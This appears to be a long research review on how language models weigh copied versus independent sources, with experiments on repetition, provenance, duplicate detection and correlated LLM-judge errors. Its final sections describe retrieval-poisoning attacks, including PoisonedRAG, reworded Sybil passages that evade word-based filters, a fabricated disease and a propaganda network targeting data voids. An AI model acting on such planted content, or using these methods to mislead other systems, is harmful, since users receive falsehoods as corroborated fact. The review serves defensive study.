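| Two accounts, named together above a single table | 6 points |
| One account, with its table printed twice | 30 points |

The models moved almost five times as far for one source that repeated itself (bottom row) as for two sources (middle row). Repetition also overturned the ranking, since all 13 models favoured the social media version over the government's when the social media table was printed twice, whether it came from one account or two.

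A reader might reasonably give two agreeing accounts some weight against one agency, but there is no clear reason for that weight to depend on whether their shared table appears once or twice. These models were responding mainly to the amount of text on each side.

The models had to answer without reasoning first, and a model that can write out its reasoning might do better. Offering them the option "Can't be answered" made little difference. Most models chose it less than half the time, although the unattributed tables gave no reason to prefer one version over another.

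### The same words in more records

Adding a copy of a document increases the number of words as well as the number of documents. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* separates these two changes by varying only how the text is divided. The experimenters gave four small open models 160 words supporting one answer to a question, either as one record or as four records of 40 words each, with the same words in the same order.

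Splitting one document into four records raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points, while merging four separate sources into one record lowered the probability of their answer by 9 to 32 points. Search tools routinely cut long pages into pieces before passing them to a model, so a software setting can change how much weight the model gives one author.

The extra records also added headings and separators. In a stricter version of the test, both prompts had six labelled slots and exactly the same length, and only the placement of the words differed. The effect shrank to between 0.6 and 13 points, though it kept the same direction in all 16 comparisons and was clearly above zero in 12. So much of the original effect probably came from the formatting around the text.

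The same experimenters wrote material for 48 pairs of fictional products. One set of four short texts restated a single marketing brief in four genres. The other set drew on four separate sources: a laboratory, a panel, an endurance test and service data. The table shows how much each set gained from appearing as four records instead of one.

| Model | One marketing brief | Four separate roots |
|---|---|---|
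| Qwen3-8B | +18 points | −4 points |
| Qwen3-4B | +10 points | +5 points |
| Phi-4-mini | +27 points | +16 points |
| Mistral-7B | −4 points | +3 points |

Three of the four models gave the larger bonus to the marketing campaign. The texts in the two sets differ, so this does not show that the models prefer campaigns, but there is no sign that they distinguished the set with more support. The averages also hide large variation. For Qwen3-8B, splitting the material with four roots added 41 points with the records in one order and subtracted 50 with the order reversed.

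### Crediting a separate root

However, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, found that many models do respond to independence, at least when the text makes clear where each report came from. They wrote 500 fictional scenarios in which original observers record a disputed fact and messengers pass those records on without adding anything. They then asked 13 models 48 questions about each scenario.

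One sequence of questions changes a single feature at a time. First, the same report appears twice. Then a second messenger delivers the repeat, still from the same record. Finally, the second messenger's report comes from a separate record by another observer. This last step changes the number of roots but not the number of messages or messengers. The table shows by how many percentage points each step shifted the choices of six of the models.

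| Model | Same report repeated | Second messenger, same record | Second messenger, separate record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2 | +6 | +59 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −7 | +8 | +20 |
| Grok 4.3 | −3 | +7 | +35 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +17 | +10 | +27 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3 | +1 | +75 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23 | −1 | +42 |

The separate record affected all six models more than either the repetition or the second messenger did. GPT-5.4 came closest to the ideal pattern, with almost no response to a repetition or a second messenger and a large response to a separate record. Claude Opus 4.7 responded to all three changes. The repetition and the second messenger added no evidence, but together they moved it by 27 points, as much as the separate record did. Repeating a report shifted GPT-6 Sol's choices by 23 points in the opposite direction.

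These scenarios have no correct answer while the dispute is open, so a response of 75 points is not necessarily better than one of 42. This also makes it hard to tell whether newer models are improving. A separate record has less effect on GPT-6 Sol than on GPT-5.4, and less on Qwen3.8-27B than on Qwen3.5-27B. That would be an improvement if the older models gave the separate record too much weight.

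The effect of independence on a model also depends on what else is in the text. In another part of the experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied independence together with the quality of the evidence and the sources' past accuracy. Independence then moved GPT-6 Sol by less than 1 point, likely because past accuracy, which moved it by 94 points, had already decided nearly every case.

### Knowing the origin and using it

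A model may fail to discount a copy because it doesn't identify the document as a copy, or because it does but doesn't use that information in its answer. Zhang and colleagues could distinguish between failing to identify information and failing to use it for one kind of information, the sources' track records. Qwen3.8-27B correctly identified the source with the better record 99.5% of the time, but its choices did not change at all when the experimenters swapped the two records. GPT-6 Sol identified the source with the better record every time, and the swap reversed all its choices.

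*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tests for the same gap using real medical papers. A large clinical trial often produces several publications, such as a main report and a later analysis of the same patients. The later paper can add useful detail, but it does not count as a second trial.

One test case is the claim that the drug erenumab reduces the frequency of migraines. The model first receives passages from the main report of a trial called STRIVE. The experimenters have two papers they can add, a later analysis of STRIVE and the report of a different trial, ARISE. In one task, the model receives both papers and must identify which comes from an independent study. In a separate task, with no memory of the first, it receives only one of them and assesses the evidence as a whole. Its answer includes a field for whether the added paper provides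 independent corroboration.

GPT-5.5 picked out the independent trial in all 10 attempts on each of three drug questions. In the separate task, it wrongly marked the second paper from the original trial as independent corroboration in all 15 attempts. It made the same mistake in 4 of 5 attempts on each of two later cases. Some smaller models also made this mistake, including Qwen3-4B, which had scored 10 out of 10 on recognising the independent trials.

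The error is clear-cut, because trial registries show which papers belong to which trial. GPT-5.5 could notice repetition in other cases. In the control conditions, which included exact repeats of a passage, it correctly reported a duplicate or no change in all 45 attempts. But it failed to recognize that the second paper, which had a new title and a new analysis, used the same patients.

When Krishna and colleagues told GPT-5.5 how the papers in one case were related, it stopped making the mistake, while Qwen3-4B kept making it. GPT-5.5 could therefore apply the rule when given the relevant fact, and could work out that fact when asked, but it did not do both unprompted. We can't tell from a handful of medical questions how common this is, and the models may have read about these trials in training. Still, asking a model whether two documents share an origin is a poor test of whether it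 will take the answer into account.

Schuster and colleagues found a similar mismatch. They asked their models which of two kinds of source was more credible, and compared the answers with the sources the models had followed when the tables disagreed. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the model said one kind was more credible but had followed the other.

### Measuring the error against an exact answer

Shao and colleagues supplied the missing reference answer by giving models the kind of case used to calculate the exact values in the previous section, but with two sources that each issue three reports. The prompt states how the reports arose, which ones share a source and how strongly errors in reports from the same source are correlated, so it gives enough information to calculate the exact probability.

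From each model's answers, the experimenters worked out how many independent reports it was treating three agreeing reports from one source as being worth.

| Correlation between reports | Correct value | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 0.8 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave the reports almost exactly the right weight. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, over-counted at every level of correlation. It treated three pure copies, which together are worth one report, as worth 2.9. The same error with three copies of one Kelmsworth document, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would put the probability of the collapse at 45% instead of 18%. GPT-6 Luna gave all the reports too little weight and stayed close to the starting probability.

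This is the best evidence that stronger models can discount dependent reports correctly. Size may not be the reason, because Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reasoned before answering, while the experimenters had turned reasoning off for Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. The two successful models might still fail on ordinary documents, because the prompt gave them the correlation as a number, which no web page does. GPT-5.5 was also reasoning when it miscounted the medical trials, and in that test it had to notice for itself that the trials might share an origin.

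Telling a model where documents came from can also make it discount them too much. Shao and colleagues cite another experiment with exact answers, *Copies or Sources?*, in which such statements also weakened the effect of documents that were not copies. The loss was small, at most 0.12 in log-odds, or about 3 percentage points for a claim that starts at 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro made a much larger error of the same kind when it completely rejected the labelled wire stories.

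### The same mistakes in people

Human readers are a fairer comparison for language models than a perfect reasoner, and they make many of the same mistakes. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people rate a statement as more accurate if they have seen it before, which is called the illusory truth effect. Schuster and colleagues compare this effect with their own results, and cite work in which a single repetition was enough to produce it and in which repetition outweighed the credibility of the source.

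That effect concerns familiarity, and it can occur when nobody is counting sources. Two other lines of research are closer to the Kelmsworth problem. The psychologists Sami Yousif, Rosie Aboody and Frank Keil found that people were about as confident in a conclusion when all the reports supporting it relied on one primary source as when each report relied on a different one. This "illusion of consensus", as they called it, appeared even in people who had just said that agreement among independent sources was more believable. GPT-5.5 similarly could identify the independent trial and still miscount.

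The economists Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann studied correlation neglect, the habit of treating related signals as if they were separate. Their participants estimated quantities from signals that partly repeated one another, and many counted the shared part more than once. Participants varied widely in how much they did this, and most could do the necessary arithmetic. Their estimates improved a good deal when the experimenters drew their attention to the overlap.

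## Tracing shared origins and correcting the count

A reader who knows which documents share an origin can correct the count. Often the reader has only the documents themselves, and these are sometimes not enough, because by Bara's theorem identical reports can warrant different conclusions.

### Why the reports alone cannot settle it

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and someone who is right 70% of the time asserts it. A second report then says the same thing. If it is a copy, it adds nothing, and the claim's probability is 70%. If it comes from a separate observer who is also right 70% of the time, Bayes' rule gives

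$$\frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2+0.3^2}=\frac{0.49}{0.58}\approx 0.845.$$

A rule that uses only the two reports has the same input in both cases, so it must give the same answer in both. The correct answers are 14.5 points apart, so the rule's answer is wrong by at least 7.2 points in one of the cases. Picking the answer at random does not help, because the expected errors in the two cases still add up to at least 14.5 points. This holds even if the rule uses the exact reliability of each report, which readers seldom know.

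For the five Kelmsworth documents, the correct answer is 18% if one person wrote them all and 78% if five people wrote them separately. Any rule that uses only their text gives the same answer in both cases, so it is off by at least 30 points in one of them.

A reader who is unsure about the reports' origins can average over that uncertainty, as the earlier calculations with *s* did. In the 70% example, a reader who thinks copying and independence equally likely should give the claim a probability of 75%, which is consistent with Bara's theorem. But that figure is 5 points too high if the second report is a copy and 9 points too low if it is not. The reader must also get the even odds on copying from somewhere other than the two reports.

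### Thirty-two reports on one memo

Bara then measured how much miscounting matters. A small language model read memos about the quarterly revenue of invented companies. No memo stated the total, so the model had to calculate it from three figures, one given as a percentage and another as a growth rate, and it often made mistakes. Each memo also differed from the company's true revenue by a random amount. A program combined the model's reports into an estimate with a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time.

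A naive version of the program treated every report as independent. With one report, its interval contained the true revenue 94.0% of the time. With 32 reports on the same memo, this coverage fell to 26.3%, because the program narrowed the interval as if the reports came from 32 separate memos. When 16 reports came from 16 different memos, coverage was 92.7%, the same as for a program given full information about their origins. The shared origin caused the failure, rather than the number of reports.

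Knowing the roots did not fully solve the problem. One version of the program accounted for the shared memo but assumed that the model's misreadings of it were unrelated, and its coverage still fell as low as 85.0%. The misreadings had a correlation of 0.72, because the model tended to make the same mistake each time it read a memo. Allowing for this correlation brought coverage back to between 94% and 95%. On these figures, 32 reports on one memo are worth about 1.2 independent reports, rather than the 2.8 given earlier, which assumed unrelated misreadings.

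Bara also tested a filter that groups reports by how similar their written explanations are and counts each group once. Each test used four reports, drawn from either one memo or four, with explanations in either similar or different vocabulary. Changing the vocabulary shifted the average number of groups by 1.4, while going from one memo to four shifted it by 0.04, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The filter could wrongly merge reports from different memos or wrongly separate reports from the same memo. At every similarity threshold, at least one of these error rates was 85% or higher.

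However, the explanations came from fixed templates that contained nothing specific to any memo, so the filter had no evidence of shared origin to find. The experiment shows that wording can completely mislead such a filter, but it doesn't measure how often this happens with ordinary documents. Real copies usually keep names, figures and whole sentences from the original, and several methods search for these.

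### Looking for copied text

The oldest method is near-duplicate detection. Metales and colleagues applied it to 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019. Their detector breaks the start of each article into overlapping runs of five words. For two articles with the sets of runs *A* and *B*, it estimates the share of all the runs that appear in both:

$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

It links articles from different outlets when this share is at least about 0.6. By this standard, 18.9% of the articles had a near-copy at another outlet. The true percentage is higher because the sample contained only about 28% of the full collection, so many articles' near-copies were missing from it.

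Searching for agency credits would have missed many of these copies. In a sample of 150 linked pairs, 123 were real copies, but only 52 of those were agency stories. Another 40 came from newspapers with the same owner, and 22 were syndicated pieces such as columns. The other 27 pairs were false matches, all caused by shared boilerplate such as login pages.

To see what the detector missed, Metales and colleagues edited 200 articles the way a newspaper might edit agency copy, removing the credit and the first line and cutting the last 30%. The detector linked 92% of these to the originals. Three language models then paraphrased the same 200 articles, keeping every fact, name and number, and the detector linked none of the paraphrased versions. Since paraphrasing an article now costs almost nothing, this method mainly catches copying that nobody has tried to hide.

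### Looking for new names and figures

A rewrite changes the words but usually keeps the names, dates and figures. A reporter who investigates separately tends to add some, perhaps another witness or a different estimate of the damage. Metales and colleagues built a test on this difference. If *E*(*x*) is the set of names, dates, figures and quotations in a report *x*, the novelty of a later report *r* compared with an earlier report *o* is

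$$N(r\mid o)=\frac{|E(r)\setminus E(o)|}{|E(r)|},$$

the share of items in *r* that do not appear in *o*. The test treats *r* as a copy if this is below 0.4. If the Kelmsworth memoir contains ten such items and eight of them are also in the newspaper article, its novelty is 0.2 and the test classes it as a copy.

| Later report | Share that the test classed as copies |
|---|---|
| Rewrite by the model phi4 | 91% |
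| Rewrite by phi4 with three or four invented details | 74% |
| News story based on the same source as the earlier one | 17% |
| Independent report of the same event | 1% |

The 17% figure is a serious weakness for ordinary reading. Journalists who work from a press release or an agency story usually add names and figures of their own, so the test counts most of their stories as separate sources. It also ignores what a report claims about the people it names, so it treats "the minister confirmed it" and "the minister denied it" the same. A standard comparison of word frequencies separated rewrites from independent reports about as well as this test did.

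### Removing copies before a model reads them

The small judge models in the previous section ignored a note that several reports shared one source. If the extra copies are removed, the judge doesn't have to discount them. Metales and colleagues inserted true and false claims into 15,084 real news articles and grouped the articles with both detectors. For each group, the judges saw only the name of the outlet that published the earliest article and the sentence stating the claim. They never read the articles themselves. The table shows the share of claims that two judges accepted with and without this filter.

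| Claims | phi4, unfiltered | phi4, filtered | Llama 3.2, unfiltered | Llama 3.2, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |
| Lies in reprints | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| Lies in rewrites | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| Lies in rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| Lies from two colluding outlets | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |

The row for reprints makes the filter look better than it is, because the experimenters used the same text detector to find those reprints. The rows for rewrites do not have this problem, and they show a large improvement.

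Removing copies also lowered acceptance of true claims, by 2.4 points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama 3.2. The drop was larger for Llama 3.2 because repetition had made it more likely to accept true claims as well as false ones. In a simulated news stream, however, removing copies lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's acceptance of copied lies only from 75% to 65%, because that model tends to believe even a single report.

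The filter detected copying, so it did nothing about collusion, in which two outlets agree on a lie and write it up separately.

A system could also do without the judge and accept any claim that appears in two groups of articles that the detector has not linked. In the simulation, with the text detector alone, this rule accepted 57% of the copied lies and only 50% of the truths, because the other half of the truths had a single origin. If the detector links each copy with a probability of 0.92, it links all ten copies of a lie only 0.92¹⁰, or 43%, of the time. In the other 57% of cases, it treats at least one copy as a new source and the rule accepts the lie, so a liar can raise the chance of acceptance by sending more copies.

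That calculation assumes that the detector misses each copy independently, which may be too pessimistic. When phi4 rewrote each of 20 articles ten times, the novelty test missed at least one rewrite for 15% of the articles. If the misses had been independent, that figure would have been 46%. Some articles are harder to recognise after a rewrite than others.

### Asking where the support comes from

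A model can trace each document's support to its origin instead of comparing texts. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) audited 256 answers from Yuanbao, the search assistant of the Chinese company Tencent. All of the answers had passed the service's own correctness check, but 85 of them, or a third, cited several web pages that led back to a single evidence root.

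Zhao and colleagues then wrote 1,160 test cases, each with a question, some retrieved documents and an answer with citations. A model must work through a fixed series of checks, including whether the cited support comes from at least two independent roots and whether the answer overlooks a conflict between documents. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, reached the right final verdict in 38% of cases. After training on similar examples, it reached 84%, close to the 87% scored by the best model in the comparison, which is about 80 times larger.

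They also used the small model's verdicts as a reward for training another model to write answers. The share of its answers that passed the check for independent roots rose from 31% to 62%, according to a separate judge. The retrieved documents stayed the same, so the improvement came from how the answers used and cited them.

This is more promising than comparing wording, because a model can notice an agency credit or a phrase such as "according to the museum." But those clues are part of the documents, so a forger can leave them out or make them up, and the model is then again in the situation that Bara's theorem describes.

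Records kept outside the documents, such as the registration numbers of medical trials, are harder to fake. Krishna and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 these numbers and told it to combine the evidence trial by trial. In two cases, this stopped the model from counting a second paper on the same trial as independent corroboration, and it still credited the paper from a separate trial. Other models benefited less consistently.

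The instruction left every paper in the context, so the model could still use any details the later paper added. The Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide to reviewing medical evidence, likewise recommends linking all the reports of one study while keeping the useful information from each.

### What a verified history can establish

Authenticated provenance is a record of a document's origin that readers can check without relying on claims in the document itself. For example, a digital signature can show which publisher released a page, and a log can show which files a program opened before it wrote a summary.

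Such a record can prove that a report adds nothing. If the log shows that a program produced the museum page from the newspaper article alone, a reader who has the article can ignore the page. But Bara notes that a language model asked only to paraphrase the article may still correct or supplement it from what it learned in training, which makes its training data another root.

Proving that two reports are independent is much harder. Their records may list entirely different roots but omit something that influenced both. Two Kelmsworth historians might cite different archives after hearing the same story from one schoolteacher. Even when the record shows a shared root, a reader can't tell from that alone how strongly the two reports depend on each other, and so can't know how much to discount them.

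A hoaxer can also sign a hoax, and can register five publishers and sign it with each one unless something makes publishers hard to register. Bara points out that rewarding independence gives people a reason to hide what they copied, and leaves open how to design a system that rewards honesty about sources.

Privacy is another obstacle. A journalist may want to show that two informants are different people without naming either. Bara suggests that cryptographic proofs might allow this, but does not build such a system.

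### The cost of discounting too much

Counting several documents as one source because their independence is hard to prove can also cause a large error. A reader who counts five separate Kelmsworth authors as one is off by 60 points, just as far as a reader who counts five copies as five witnesses.

Shao and colleagues measured this effect exactly, using the test cases described earlier, in which two sources each issue three reports. Each source has a view, which may be wrong, and each of its reports may misstate that view. The table shows how much evidence the second and third agreeing reports from one source add, in units of one independent report.

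| Correlation between reports from one source | Second report adds | Third report adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the source's view is right 75% of the time, and each report misstates it 20% of the time. A second agreeing report makes a misstatement much less likely, so a third adds little. However many reports draw on the source, together they are never worth more than about 1.8 independent reports, because they only reveal the source's view.

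The next table scores three simple ways of counting by the mean squared difference between the resulting probability and the exact one, so a perfect score is zero.

| Correlation | Count every report as independent | Use only each source's earliest report | Use each source's majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.019 |
| 0.3 | 0.009 | 0.024 | 0.005 |
| 0.6 | 0.021 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.030 | 0 | 0 |

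Using only the earliest report from each source is worse than ignoring dependence when the correlation is 0 or 0.3. Taking the majority within each source does better than both methods at correlations of 0.3 and 0.6, because it still counts each source once but uses all three reports to infer the source's claim.

Shao and colleagues then told four models to use only the earliest report from each source. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol had needed no correction, but they followed the instruction. When the reports were really independent, their mean squared error rose from almost nothing to 0.044, a typical error of about 21 percentage points.

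Claude Haiku 5.5 tends to over-count, so the instruction reduced its error by 0.030 when the reports were pure copies but increased it by 0.030 when they were independent. GPT-6 Luna, which gives reports too little weight, mostly failed to follow the instruction, but its answers to the independent cases improved slightly.

A more careful note explained that a copy adds nothing but that different reports from one source may add something, and it warned against both over-counting and under-counting. It did almost no harm, never increasing the error by more than 0.0002 across the four models and all levels of correlation. But it also helped less where help was most needed, reducing Claude Haiku 5.5's error on pure copies by only 0.003. The careful note still seems the safer choice for someone who knows neither how a model counts nor how its documents are related, because "Count each source once"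 is a good instruction only when the reports are close to being copies.

### Why a second model is a weak check

Another option is to ask a second model whether the first judged the documents correctly. The second model's agreement needs the same analysis as any other report, because it adds less evidence than it appears to if the two models tend to make the same mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, which would raise this figure even for unrelated models, but shared errors make agreement weaker evidence whatever their cause. Pairs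 of more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. They also found that a model used to grade others inflates the scores of weaker models, because it marks as correct the mistakes it would have made itself.

Newer models also make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. By the formula for dependent reports, the three together provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

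Suppose two judges are each right 92% of the time and their errors have this correlation, so that when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time. Their agreement then raises the chance that the first is right only from 92% to 95%. If their errors were unrelated, agreement would raise it to over 99%.

Adding weaker models makes a panel more varied but not necessarily more accurate. Hossain and colleagues found that six leading models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and that adding five small open models raised this to 3.8. But the small models also made many more mistakes, and the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies.

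Many models can all agree and still be wrong. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, although independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the panel's overall shortfall. Kohli treated the majority opinion of 100 people as correct, but people disagree about many of the sentence pairs, so some of the apparent errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences that the models shared.

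*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined cases where a specialised judging model had been confidently wrong, as measured against reference answers. A panel of three stronger language models gave the same wrong answer in 82 of 83 cases. Such near-complete agreement is a reason to check whether some of the reference answers are wrong, which polling more models cannot settle.

*JuryProbe* (2026) proposes identifying the situations in which a panel's agreement is likely to reflect shared errors, and checking the panel's answers in those situations against source material. For the Kelmsworth case, that material would have to come from outside the file. A second model rereading the same five pages would rely on the same original sources as the first and probably misread the pages in similar ways, whereas the first model would gain a new source if it found the county's bridge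 repair accounts for 1911.

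## Fabricated documents that a model retrieves

A model that searches for more evidence about Kelmsworth may find only what a hoaxer has posted online. The hoaxer only has to outnumber the honest writers whose pages come up for one question, not all those on the web.

Search tools rank pages by how well they match a query, so a page written to answer that query ranks high. Accurate pages about Kelmsworth might describe the market or mention someone crossing the bridge in 1920, but people rarely write pages to say that a bridge did not fall. A search for "Kelmsworth bridge collapse 1911" will therefore tend to rank six hoax pages above the one accurate page that contradicts them.

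Suppose another hoaxer writes six pages claiming that the Brooklyn Bridge fell in 1911. In both cases, the model finds all six pages and wrongly treats them as independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, so it multiplies the odds of a collapse by 64. It then finds one honest history that does not mention a collapse. If there had been a collapse, a history of the Brooklyn Bridge would have mentioned it 99% of the time, and a history of Kelmsworth perhaps 20% of the time.

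| Probability of a collapse in 1911 | Brooklyn Bridge | Kelmsworth bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Before searching | 0.0001% | 10% |
| After six hoax pages | 0.006% | 88% |
| After an honest history with no collapse in it | 0.00006% | 85% |

The miscount is harmless for the Brooklyn Bridge because the model already knows a lot about the bridge, and an honest historian's silence about a collapse there is strong evidence against it. The model has neither protection for Kelmsworth, so the same miscount decides what it concludes. Researchers call a topic with so little reliable coverage a data void.

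### Planted passages in databases

Security researchers first measured the problem on databases they controlled. In the best-known early experiment, *PoisonedRAG* (2024) added five passages per question to a database, each supporting a wrong answer the researchers had chosen. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from retrieved documents.) With one combination of search tool and model, the system gave the chosen answer more than 90% of the time.

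Later work found that such attacks often fail in more realistic systems. These systems usually cut documents into pieces and rank the pieces a second time. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* reports that many existing attacks become much weaker after the second ranking. In a preliminary case study, Thornton (2026) tested attacks on a collection of 156,000 documents from a network security company. Attacks that were not adapted to the collection never succeeded, while adapted ones always reached first or second place in the search results. The failure of unadapted attacks is therefore little reassurance for the open web, where anyone can run a search and see which pages theirs must outrank.

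The wording of planted passages also matters. *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (Lee and Kim, 2026) compared six near-identical passages supporting a wrong answer with six differently worded ones. In a Sybil attack, a term Bara traces to a 2002 paper by Douceur, one participant poses as many. The planted passages made claims but gave the model no commands. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, read the six planted passages together with two that supported the correct answer and two others.

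| What the model answered | Six near-identical passages | Six differently worded passages |
|---|---|---|
| The planted answer | 4% | 23% |
| The correct answer | 16% | 19% |
| No answer | 38% | 31% |
| Something else | 41% | 27% |

Rewording the documents made the planted answer more than five times as common. This looks like the mistake Gemini 2.5 Pro made with reworded news reports, when it treated varied wording as corroboration. A filter that compared words caught every set of copies but none of the reworded sets.

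The copies also did a lot of damage, since the model seldom gave the correct answer in either condition. Lee and Kim's scoring exaggerates the damage because it required an exact match, so some answers in the bottom row were probably correct but phrased differently.

When the planted passages had to rank high enough in the search results to be retrieved, five models gave the planted answer 15% to 22% of the time, up from about 1% without them. The questions came from standard trivia collections, and the database was Wikipedia, so accurate evidence was usually available. The attack would probably succeed more often on questions like the one about Kelmsworth.

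### An invented disease

In 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a condition called bixonimania that supposedly caused sore, pinkish eyelids after too much screen time. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *Bixonimania* (2026), two blog posts about it appeared on 15 March, followed by two preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed) on 26 April and 6 May. She had made up the word, so every page that used it was hers.

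In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she said that when she told chatbots about the symptoms, they first suggested well-documented conditions, conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled out other explanations and mentioned her screen time. The OECD entry *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026), whose summary is AI-generated, lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the chatbots that repeated the hoax.

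Osmanovic Thunström left obvious clues that the papers were fake. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and she wrote in the methods section that the whole paper was made up. A careful reader could have rejected the papers without knowing where they came from. The chatbots may have seen only short extracts without the admission, but a malicious author would not have included such an admission in the first place.

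The newsletter aicentral reports that a paper in the medical journal *Cureus* then cited the fake preprints, and that the journal retracted it after *Nature* inquired. Osmanovic Thunström thinks this citation made the condition look more real to the chatbots. By then, at least five documents mentioned bixonimania: two blog posts, two preprints and a journal article. All of them relied on the same evidence, which she had invented. The preprint server has since removed both preprints, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

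The experiment shows that the hoax could work, but not how often it did. Osmanovic Thunström attributes the result largely to training data, though she also mentions that chatbots read the web in real time. She noticed the effect almost immediately, which suggests that search played a part, because search engines add new pages much more often than companies train new models.

### The Pravda network

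The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites. CheckFirst's *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026) counts more than 15 million articles on 88 sites in 47 languages. All of them are republished from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels and official websites, so one can infer almost nothing about the number of original sources from the number of articles. Few people seem to read the sites; The Decoder reports that one had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

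NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, concluded that a Moscow-based network intended its false stories for chatbots to read. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports that when NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on the network's false stories, they repeated them in 33% of their answers. According to The Decoder, the test used 15 stories, and the chatbots debunked them in 48% of answers and gave no clear verdict in 18%.

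Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disputed this result in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* ("Grooming" means flooding the web with falsehoods so that language models pick them up.) They complained that NewsGuard had not published its full set of questions or scoring rules, had chosen obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and had counted some claims as repeated when the chatbot had flagged them as disinformation. The Decoder's figures list debunkings separately, so the last complaint depends on how NewsGuard scored individual answers.

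They ran their own test in April 2025. They put each of 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited a Pravda site, nearly all from Copilot, and only four of these used the site to support a false claim.

All 34 citations were in answers to the ten narrow questions, which asked about details that mainstream news outlets had not covered. That is 11% of those answers. The three questions about widely debunked stories produced none. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that chatbots cite Pravda sites because of data voids, and saw little sign that grooming works.

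The two explanations are more compatible than this suggests. Alyukov and colleagues reasoned that successful grooming would produce citations on all kinds of questions, which is a reasonable test of whether the network had changed what models learn in training. But someone who plants pages for search tools to find will succeed mainly on questions that nobody else has covered. The pattern is therefore about equally likely whether the network targets gaps or fills them by accident. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that someone can create a data void deliberately.

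Evidence about intent has to come from elsewhere. In June 2026, Bloomberg reported on 73 leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Russian company separate from the firm that Western governments link to Pravda. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarises the investigation in Ukrainian. The documents describe plans to influence search engines and chatbots through sites resembling Wikipedia, including about 200,000 pages aimed at Germany. Bloomberg found that the company had built at least three such sites about Armenia before a hosting provider blocked them. The documents show that some propagandists intend to fill search results with pages that refer to one another, but not that they succeed.

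Two more audits appeared in 2026. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that the British think tank Demos examined answers about claims from one sanctioned Russian outlet. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics chosen because mainstream outlets had hardly covered them.

| Audit | Questions about | Answers that repeated or supported the claims |
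|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 15 false stories from Pravda | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 | Ten narrow claims and three widely debunked ones | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims from one sanctioned outlet | about 17% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Topics with little mainstream coverage | about 70% |

GDI counted contested claims as well as false ones and deliberately chose topics on which models have the least information, so these figures are not evidence that chatbots became worse between 2025 and 2026. The differences do fit the calculation for the two bridges, in which the risk depends heavily on how much honest coverage a question has. The average risk over a mixed set of questions can therefore be low even when the risk for some of them is high.

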